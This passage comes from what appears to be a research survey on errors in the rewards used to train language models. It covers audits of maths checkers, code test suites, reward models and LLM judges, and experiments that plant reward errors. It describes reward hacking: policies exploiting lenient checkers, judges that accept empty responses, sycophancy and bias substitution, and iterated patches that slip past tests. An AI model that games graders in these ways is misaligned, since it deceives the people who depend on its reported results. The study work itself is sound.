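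Moya and colleagues also prove that false positives cannot be detected from the training record alone. The policy receives the same rewards and makes the same updates whether or not the accepted responses are correct, so no monitor given only prompts, responses, rewards and gradients can distinguish a run full of false positives from a run without them. For the same reason, no adjustment based on that record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer false positives without also suppressing correct answers. This limit does not apply when outside information about correctness is available. They construct a correction from audits of some accepted responses and prove that it reduces false positives and increases correct answers at the current policy if it is strong enough to overcome the effect of the checker's rewards.

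Their equation covers the plain gradient, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For one prompt and a very large group, that division changes only the speed of learning, so the condition for growth still holds. With many prompts, it also changes each prompt's weight, and small groups and clipping alter the update further. No comparable theory yet covers exploitable errors under group-relative updates. The evidence on those errors comes from experiments. Most recently, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with rewards from degraded checkers and also scored every rollout with an exact checker.

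## Audits of correctness checkers on fixed answers

The equations above take a checker's error rates as given. Researchers measure these rates by collecting answers from a model, determining separately which are correct, and running the checker on all of them. In these audits, answer-matching rules err mainly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites err mainly by accepting wrong programs.

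### How often answer-matching rules reject correct answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited three checkers that developers use in training. The one in the VERL training library mostly compares strings. The Qwen and Hugging Face checkers also parse LaTeX, the markup in which models write formulas. GPT-4o labelled 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets as correct or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93). The table gives results for answers by one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, as ranges across the four datasets. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

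| Checker | Precision, maths | Recall, maths | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 100% | 78–92% | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen | 100% | 86–95% | 100% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 99–100% | 88–95% | 98% | 47% |

One rule rejected the correct answer 45° when the reference was $\pi/4$. The rules also had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder questions, and the rules often misjudge answers to those questions.

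High precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, because precision also depends on how often the model is right. On the hardest maths dataset, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 87.7%. If the model got 70% of those questions right, the checker accepted about 2.5% of its wrong answers. If the checker had the same recall and false-positive rate on a policy that solves only 1% of its prompts, its precision would drop to 26%.

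The often-quoted false-negative figure of 38.5% from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a share of rejected answers only. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of about 250,000 maths problems four times. A rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the expected format. Two language models regraded these and agreed that 87,000 were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found one that the models had misjudged. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

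The 38% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The checker wrongly rejected about 9% of roughly a million answers, or around one correct answer in ten. This is consistent with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured on maths and with an audit by Cai and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, that audit found 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

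The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the policy improves, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. If the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, 4% of its rejections are mistaken when the policy is right 30% of the time, and 47% when the policy is right 90% of the time.

### One half, checked three ways

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the response ends with 0.5. A string check rejects the response because the characters differ. A numeric check converts both answers to decimals and accepts the response if their difference is small relative to the reference, say at most one part in 10,000. It accepts 0.5 because the difference is zero. A symbolic check parses both answers into algebraic expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. It also accepts 0.5 because the result is zero.

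| Response | Actually correct | String check | Numeric check | Symbolic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 0.5 | yes | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 0.50004 | no | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| one half | yes | rejects | no verdict | no verdict |

Some checkers run all three checks in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds, so the symbolic check can't undo a mistaken match by the numeric one. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested such a cascade on answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where a difference of one falls within the tolerance. The false-positive rate averaged 16% over the 1,287 test cases, but whether a given answer was accepted depended entirely on the size of the reference, not on chance.

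### Small changes of form

A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, but an added full stop can change the verdict. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite is then a false negative, and nobody has to label the answers. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted very different shares of the rewrites they were designed to handle:

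| Checker | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% |
| Hugging Face checker, set to extract LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Hugging Face checker, set to extract plain expressions | 53.8% |

The last two rows are configurations of the same library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when it was followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. If a training program gives these cases a reward of 0, they become false negatives.

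These percentages are not error rates on real answers. The string normaliser did best here, but the string-based checker did worst in Huang and colleagues' audit. One likely reason is that about half of Xin's rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, which a normaliser is good at removing.

In practice, the choice of rule may matter much less. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examines about 200,000 responses to maths prompts from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. An exact string match rewarded 24.7% of them, and the most lenient of four rules rewarded 26.3%. Switching between these two rules changed the sign of an advantage in only 0.83% of the groups. All four rules may still miss the same correct answers, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

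Xin's program took the last expression inside a LaTeX box as the final answer in each response. If there was no box, it looked for the phrase "answer is", and if that was missing too, it used the last non-empty line. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from the Tülu 3 project showing that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

The prompt affects whether there is an answer to extract. A *template* wraps the question in fixed text, such as an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave maths questions to two models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

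| Model | Question alone | Qwen template | DeepSeek-R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.1% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

These scores don't separate wrong answers from correct ones that the checker couldn't read, so they don't show that extraction alone caused the drop. The effect also depends on the model. Llama and DeepSeek models attempted an answer more often with the DeepSeek-R1 template than without it.

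Templates can make training look more effective than it is. With a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 40% under all three prompts. Under the DeepSeek-R1 template, the score rose by about 32 points, but about 25 of those only restored what the model could already do without a template. Training doesn't always make answers easier to read, either. On 500 MATH questions, Liu, Chen and colleagues found more unformatted responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero than from its base model.

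### Errors on the same prompt

The correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, between a checker's errors on responses to the same prompt, comes from Xin's second audit, which covers 24,998 groups of eight responses to prompts from MATH, GSM8K and a third dataset, DeepMath-103K. The statistic is an *intraclass correlation*. It is about 0 if errors fall on groups as chance would scatter them, and 1 if the checker misjudges either all eight responses in a group or none. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. For a group of size $k$ and a correlation $\rho$, the effective sample size is

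$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53} = 1.70$$

The error rate therefore varies between groups as much as if each group contained only 1.7 independent responses. Larger groups would barely reduce this variation if the correlation stayed the same, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.9.

The correlation depends on the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Groups | Correlation of errors |
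|---|---|---|
| Unit written as text | 2,444 | 0.00 |
| Trailing whitespace | 1,723 | 0.09 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.38 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.59 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.66 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.69 |

Stray spaces at the end of a response vary from one rollout to the next. But if the answer to a problem is $\sqrt{3}/2$, every correct response contains a root, and a checker that handles roots badly may reject them all. A partial run with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation of 0.657, which Xin treats as exploratory.

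Shared difficulty, a caveat Xin acknowledges, could by itself produce a correlation this high. Suppose a checker misjudges 54% of responses on one prompt in 20 and none on the others, and that its errors are independent within each prompt. The correlation pooled over all prompts would still be 0.53. The formulas for random errors would then hold for each prompt, but with a different $J$ for each.

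Xin computed the correlation from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without using the 5,556 human-labelled responses. Such verdicts can't reliably distinguish a false negative from a justified rejection. If the error count includes justified rejections, the correlation partly measures how hard the prompts are.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. HumanEval, an early coding benchmark of 164 tasks, has an average of 9.6 tests per task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised this to 764.1 by generating more inputs and comparing each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. One task was to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements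 but then converted the list to a set, which loses the order, and it still passed all the original tests.

The published pass rates, with one program per task, imply the following counts if the extended tests are right:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Wrong programs that the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
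| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| StarCoder-15B | 56 | 48 | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| CodeGen-2B | 40 | 34 | 6 of 130 (5%) |

The tests are the same in every row, but the false-positive rate is ten times higher for GPT-4 than for CodeGen-2B. A weak model's wrong programs usually fail on any input, while a strong model's are often nearly right. Youden's index falls from about 0.95 for CodeGen-2B to 0.49 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is based on only 39 programs, and the tasks GPT-4 fails may also have the weakest tests.

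Reference solutions contain errors too. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks.

Extended tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Zhang of MBPP, a benchmark with three tests per problem. In that study, 15.3% of the samples that failed the extended tests had passed the original ones, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Some of the HumanEval false positives may also be correct programs, although Liu, Xia and colleagues reduced this risk by writing conditions for valid inputs for 83 of the tasks.

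SWE-bench Verified is closer to real software work, with 500 tasks that each require a patch to resolve an issue in an existing Python project. Professional developers had screened the tasks, mainly for vague descriptions and for tests so specific that they would reject correct patches. This screening would not catch tests that are too lenient. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, reviewed the discrepancies by hand, and found insufficient tests in 26 tasks. Coding agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests on those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data, but the original test only covered data missing from both variables, so a patch that crashed when only one variable had gaps passed.

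The count of 26 is a minimum, since the generated tests can't reveal every gap. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies a more general weakness in the benchmark, which runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch that breaks something else can pass. Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test log. It misread test names that ran over two lines, and a corrected version exposed 79 more wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

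Test suites can also reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit by Rajan in which a language model wrote stricter tests to catch incorrect patches that the existing tests accepted. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

A proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

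Checkers do better when they can test the required property directly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses a separate program for each theorem to check whether a model's answer is a counterexample. One of the researchers judged 177 answers by hand, of which the programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76, and found no verdict caused by a faulty program. Finding no such fault in 101 accepted answers is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 3%.

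### From stored answers to a training run

An audit covers only the answers collected for it, and a policy produces far more during training. If a phrase that fools the checker appears in one response out of 10,000, an audit of 8,000 answers has a 45% chance of containing no example. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 rollouts per step in their training experiments, so the phrase would appear about 80 times in the first 100 steps even if training didn't reinforce it.

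Deliberate search can expose checker errors that an audit of fixed answers misses. In Rajan's audit, an attacker who could revise a patch after each failure got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. A policy might search less efficiently than this attacker, or never produce such patches. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed-answer audits understate how often policies produce exploitable false positives, but they found no study that measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

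Audits can also overstate the harm from false negatives, because a policy can learn to write its answers in the form the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that learned to put its answer in a LaTeX box so that the Hugging Face checker would accept it. A policy that never produces the accepted form can't learn it this way.

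## Audits of reward models and judges for sensitivity to style and phrasing

An auditor can mark a correctness checker's verdict right or wrong. A reward model returns a number such as 1.3, and nobody knows what the number should have been. Auditors therefore look at changes in the score. They rewrite a response $y$ as $y'$, changing one surface feature and keeping the content fixed, and compute

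$$\Delta = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$$

If a reward model scored only content, $\Delta$ would be near zero. Reward models use different scales, so a $\Delta$ of 2 can be large for one and trivial for another. Most audits therefore report rankings, such as how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one before and after the change. Rewriting only the correct answer shows whether the feature can outweigh correctness. Rewriting both answers in the same way should not change the ranking, so a reversal means the ranking depended on wording.

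### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. Four are recent and score near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older language model, DeBERTa.

The length test used a correct solution to each GSM8K problem, averaging 171 words, and a wrong one, averaging 184. A language model then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to questions from four datasets. The agreement test added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. It included only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

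| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, usual length | Correct beats wrong, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
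| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

The direction of the length bias depends on the model. DeBERTa ranks solutions of similar length no better than chance, so its 84% on padded solutions reflects a preference for longer ones. The other four models favor shorter solutions, and a correct solution loses 8 to 25 points when it is padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected the bias.

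All five models penalise hedging. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 27% of the time. An ideal reward would raise the score of a wrong answer when it is hedged, but hedging usually lowered it. In 19 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the plain wrong answer outscored the hedged wrong answer more than half the time. A policy can therefore easily learn to gain reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers are right. The researchers also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label scored best. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

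Some of the agreement in the last column may be a reaction to any change in the prompt. When the user suggested the *correct* answer, Skywork-Llama-8B moved another answer to the top on 11% of questions, so its 31% is probably not all agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B did this on only 0.4% of questions, so nearly all of its 58% comes from the user's opinion. Even the smaller rates matter for training, because Shapira and colleagues' theorems show how optimisation can amplify a modest preference for agreement.

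### Formatting and familiar styles

The maths pairs in the original RewardBench contain an accidental formatting cue. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats and found that ranking accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The reward models still ranked most pairs correctly, but part of their apparent skill at maths came from recognising the format.

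Style is harder to isolate because rewriting a response "in the style of Qwen" also changes other things, so Fein and colleagues used a correlation instead. For each of ten language models, they calculated the probability per byte that the model assigned to a response, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A high score means the response is especially typical of that model. Across 4,800 responses to real user prompts, the correlation between this score and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, with a maximum of 0.37.

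All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including the two built on Llama and the one built on DeBERTa. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with Qwen3-0.6B, the language model of the same family and size. The correlations therefore don't show a simple preference for text typical of related language models. The reward models may favor text typical of Qwen2.5-7B just because that model assigns higher probability to better writing. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts, which a group baseline would remove, may account for some of the association.

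### Paraphrasing prompts and responses

Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, from typos and stray quotation marks to full paraphrases, and tested ten leading reward models. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. They also trained their own reward model in the standard way. When Llama-3-70B paraphrased the prompt and both responses of each pair, this model's accuracy fell by 5 points on ordinary chat, 7 on difficult chat, 12 on safety and 5 on reasoning. The other changes lowered accuracy by between 9 and 22 points.

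Because these paraphrases altered the prompt and the responses together, the results don't show which of the two mattered. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a test that separates them by scoring the same response under three rewordings of its prompt. The test defines reliability as

$$1 - \frac{\text{variance of a response's score across rewordings}}{\text{total variance of scores}}$$

Low reliability by this measure is not always a problem for training. Subtracting the baseline removes any shift in score shared by all responses to a prompt, so a rewording affects the update only if it changes the gaps between their scores.

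Some changes to the prompt *should* alter how a reward model ranks responses. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it, with one prompt asking for a precise definition and another asking for a talk to teenagers. Each prompt also comes in two paraphrases. A good reward model would prefer the legal definition for the first request and the chatty explanation for the second, regardless of the paraphrase.

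As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. With $s$ for the human rating, the loss for each example is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 15 to 8 points on ordinary chat and from 21 to 16 on reasoning, although training had used only paraphrases. However, accuracy on the unmodified benchmark fell by 2 to 6 points. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, or to choose responses for further training. Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, preferred the results from the modified reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. It had also written the training paraphrases, so some of the advantage may come from the reward model and the judge favoring similar wording.

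### Where the biases come from

Human labellers are one source of reward models' bias towards longer responses. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot answers. If the responses differed only in length, a reward model fitted to these votes would score the longer one about 0.85 higher, which is the log-odds of 70%.

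But longer answers usually differ in more than length. They may cover an exception or show a missing step, and a labeller who prefers them for that reason isn't making a mistake. The scores of the four recent reward models correlate positively with length on RewardBench 2, at 0.27 to 0.47, yet the same models gave padded answers lower scores in the controlled test. Both results make sense if longer answers often contain more useful content and padding adds none. A developer who forced the correlation to zero would also remove some of the reward for content.

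A correlation across a whole benchmark also reflects differences between prompts. When these four models scored groups of 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between score and length was only −0.06 to +0.13. This setting is closer to GRPO's.

A reward model can also become biased when a surface feature correlates with quality in its training pairs. If most correct solutions have a boxed answer, for example, the model can fit the labels partly by detecting boxes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people regularly approve of an authoritative tone and neat formatting, so these features become part of the score. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the judge's biases become part of the score instead.

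The underlying pretrained language model is another source of bias, and the five audited models allow a rough comparison of its influence with that of reward training. Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B started from different language models but went through the same reward-training pipeline. Their rates of agreement with a wrong user differ by 7 points, and their penalties for padding differ by 6. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B are both Llama-3.1-8B models but had different reward training. They differ by 28 points on agreement and 18 on padding. In this small sample, reward training had more influence than pretraining. Fein and colleagues also cite RewardBench 2's finding that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

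### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Once an audit has identified a bias, a developer can try to remove it from the reward model. Fein and colleagues ran pairs of answers that differ in one feature through the model and averaged its internal activations separately for each kind of answer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the feature, and they removed the activations' component along that direction before the model computed its score. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, this raised accuracy on padded correct solutions from 56% to 76%. The average loss from hedging fell from about 23 points to almost nothing, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by less than a point.

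The method failed when applied to agreement with the user. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, it raised the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. It also reduced the share of the model's own errors that a correct suggestion fixed, from 96% to 28%. Agreement is often a sign of a correct answer, and the reward model seems to represent useful and harmful agreement along the same direction.

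A correction can also change the scale of the scores without affecting rankings. Removing length, hedging and answer-position effects together reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's average score gap between better and worse responses from 10.7 to 5.5. With a fixed KL penalty and an update that doesn't normalise rewards, halving the gap acts much like doubling the penalty. A benchmark that counts correct rankings wouldn't detect this change.

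A more serious problem is that the policy may exploit a different bias once the first is gone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each of three penalty strengths:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
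| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and neither did the rate at which the policy gave in to users. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both to change. It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while factual accuracy fell by 15 points, and a policy under pressure to be brief may have cut words that helped it recall the answer. Whatever the cause, the run counts as bias substitution by the paper's definitions because an untargeted feature changed and the true reward fell.

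A small calculation shows why an audit on fixed data can miss this. Measure length and stated confidence in standard deviations, and suppose that both are normally distributed over the starting policy's responses, with correlation $\rho$. Let the reward give weight $w_\ell$ to length and $w_c$ to confidence. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then shifts average confidence by

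$$\frac{w_c + \rho\, w_\ell}{\beta}$$

Suppose $w_\ell = 0.5$, $w_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, and longer answers contain more hedges, so that $\rho = -0.6$. Without a correction, the two effects cancel and confidence does not change. If the developer sets $w_\ell$ to zero, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If $\rho$ were 0 in the starting policy, confidence would rise by 0.3 standard deviations with or without the correction. In both cases, an audit on a fixed set of responses would show that the correction removed the weight on length and left the weight on confidence unchanged.

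Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no statistic computed on fixed audit data can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. This is because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. An auditor can distinguish them by measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features on responses from the optimised policies. They therefore recommend testing a corrected reward model by selecting the best of several responses or by doing a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to establish that the correction had succeeded.

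One of those works, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), illustrates the gap. Its length correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when AlpacaEval responses were pooled over all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation did not shrink, and for three of the four recent reward models it ended up negative and larger in magnitude. When AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

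### How a judge's instructions change its verdict

Unlike a reward model, a judge also takes the developer's instructions as input. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang tested 25 judge models on 880 items with human labels, using pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge evaluated each item twice under each wording. The researchers subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical instructions from its agreement across the two wordings, to separate the effect of wording from random variation in the judge's output.

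Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true. Agreement fell by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could confirm only the first two effects as larger than their 2-point threshold. One small judge, Llama-3-8B, always gave identical coherence ratings when the instructions stayed the same, but did so only 67% of the time when the wording changed.

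A training run normally keeps one set of judge instructions throughout, so the judge's sensitivity to their wording causes systematic rather than random error in the reward. Two developers who used the same judge with equivalent but differently worded instructions would train on somewhat different rewards, and repeating queries with identical instructions would not reveal the difference.

Smaller tests found larger effects. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent templates led to opposite majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions and two judges). *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used five wordings of the judge's prompt to rank four language models by the correctness of their answers to reading questions. A model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings, but each ranking used only 100 answers per task, so a few changed verdicts could reorder models of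 similar ability. The judge's agreement with humans hardly changed, so a validation study reporting only agreement would have missed the changes in rank.

### Judges' errors on answers of known correctness

Auditors can directly measure a judge's false positives and false negatives on questions that have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi collect several such results. The first two rows below come from Cai and colleagues' audit on MATH-500, and the third from El Mansouri and colleagues' test with altered reference answers.

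| Grader | False positives | False negatives | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

On a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, the judge would accept about 39% of responses, and 78% of those would be wrong. If its errors were random, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses would be 1.0 under Rad and colleagues' formula, compared with 3.1 for the rule-based checker. The reward model errs toward strictness instead, so a trained grader isn't necessarily lenient, at least on altered answers.

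A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the questions are. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. HumanEval's original tests similarly passed more of GPT-4's wrong programs. The judge rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

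Some judges even accept responses with no content, and larger judges aren't reliably safer. Qwen2.5-72B is vulnerable, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with GPT-4o's in Su and colleagues' test. An audit that uses only sincere attempts at an answer would miss this fault, which a policy can still find during training.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

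### What rubrics fix

With a separate score for each criterion, a developer can see what a rubric reward favours. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each response on every criterion and also ranked the responses. The researchers then fitted a linear reward,

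$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)$$

where $g_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Sycophancy is hard to recognise in a single response, since agreement may be sincere. For that criterion, the grader compares the response with a fresh one to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scores whether the substance changed.

The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When the researchers changed that weight to a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training. A second experiment used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric reward passed on much less of it. An ordinary reward model can use any cue in the text that predicts the labels, whereas a rubric reward can pick up a bias only through a criterion that happens to correlate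 with it.

These experiments trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which puts less optimisation pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that policies optimised against rubric rewards can exploit them, and that reweighting one criterion may change behaviour that no criterion covers.

The grader can also misjudge individual criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. The judge's false-positive rate was 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, while its false-negative rate was 6.8% on the medical ones and 4.4% on the science ones. In another test, 18 judges had balanced accuracies from 56% to 85% on the harder half of disputed criteria (guessing gives 50%).

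A better judge reduces those errors but can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the study with the medical rubrics, the researchers also trained a policy with a strong judge. Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts.

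## Experiments that plant known errors in the reward

Researchers plant errors in the reward to measure how a grader's mistakes affect the policy trained on it. An audit of stored answers shows only how often the grader errs. In these experiments, researchers choose a task with a checker they trust, corrupt its verdicts by a known rule, and train one policy on the corrupted rewards and another on the clean ones. They then score both policies with the uncorrupted checker. Any gap in accuracy beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the planted errors. Researchers can also use the uncorrupted checker to track error rates throughout training, which is rarely possible with natural errors.

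### Random flips

Rad and colleagues used this design to test their prediction that the sign of Youden's index decides whether a policy learns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The training program randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at fixed error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The table gives the average accuracy on 594 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved 12.8%.

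| Youden's index | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The boundary between learning and unlearning is at zero, as the theory predicts. The claim that errors don't change the endpoint remains untested, because no run with errors caught up with the run without errors in 1,410 steps.

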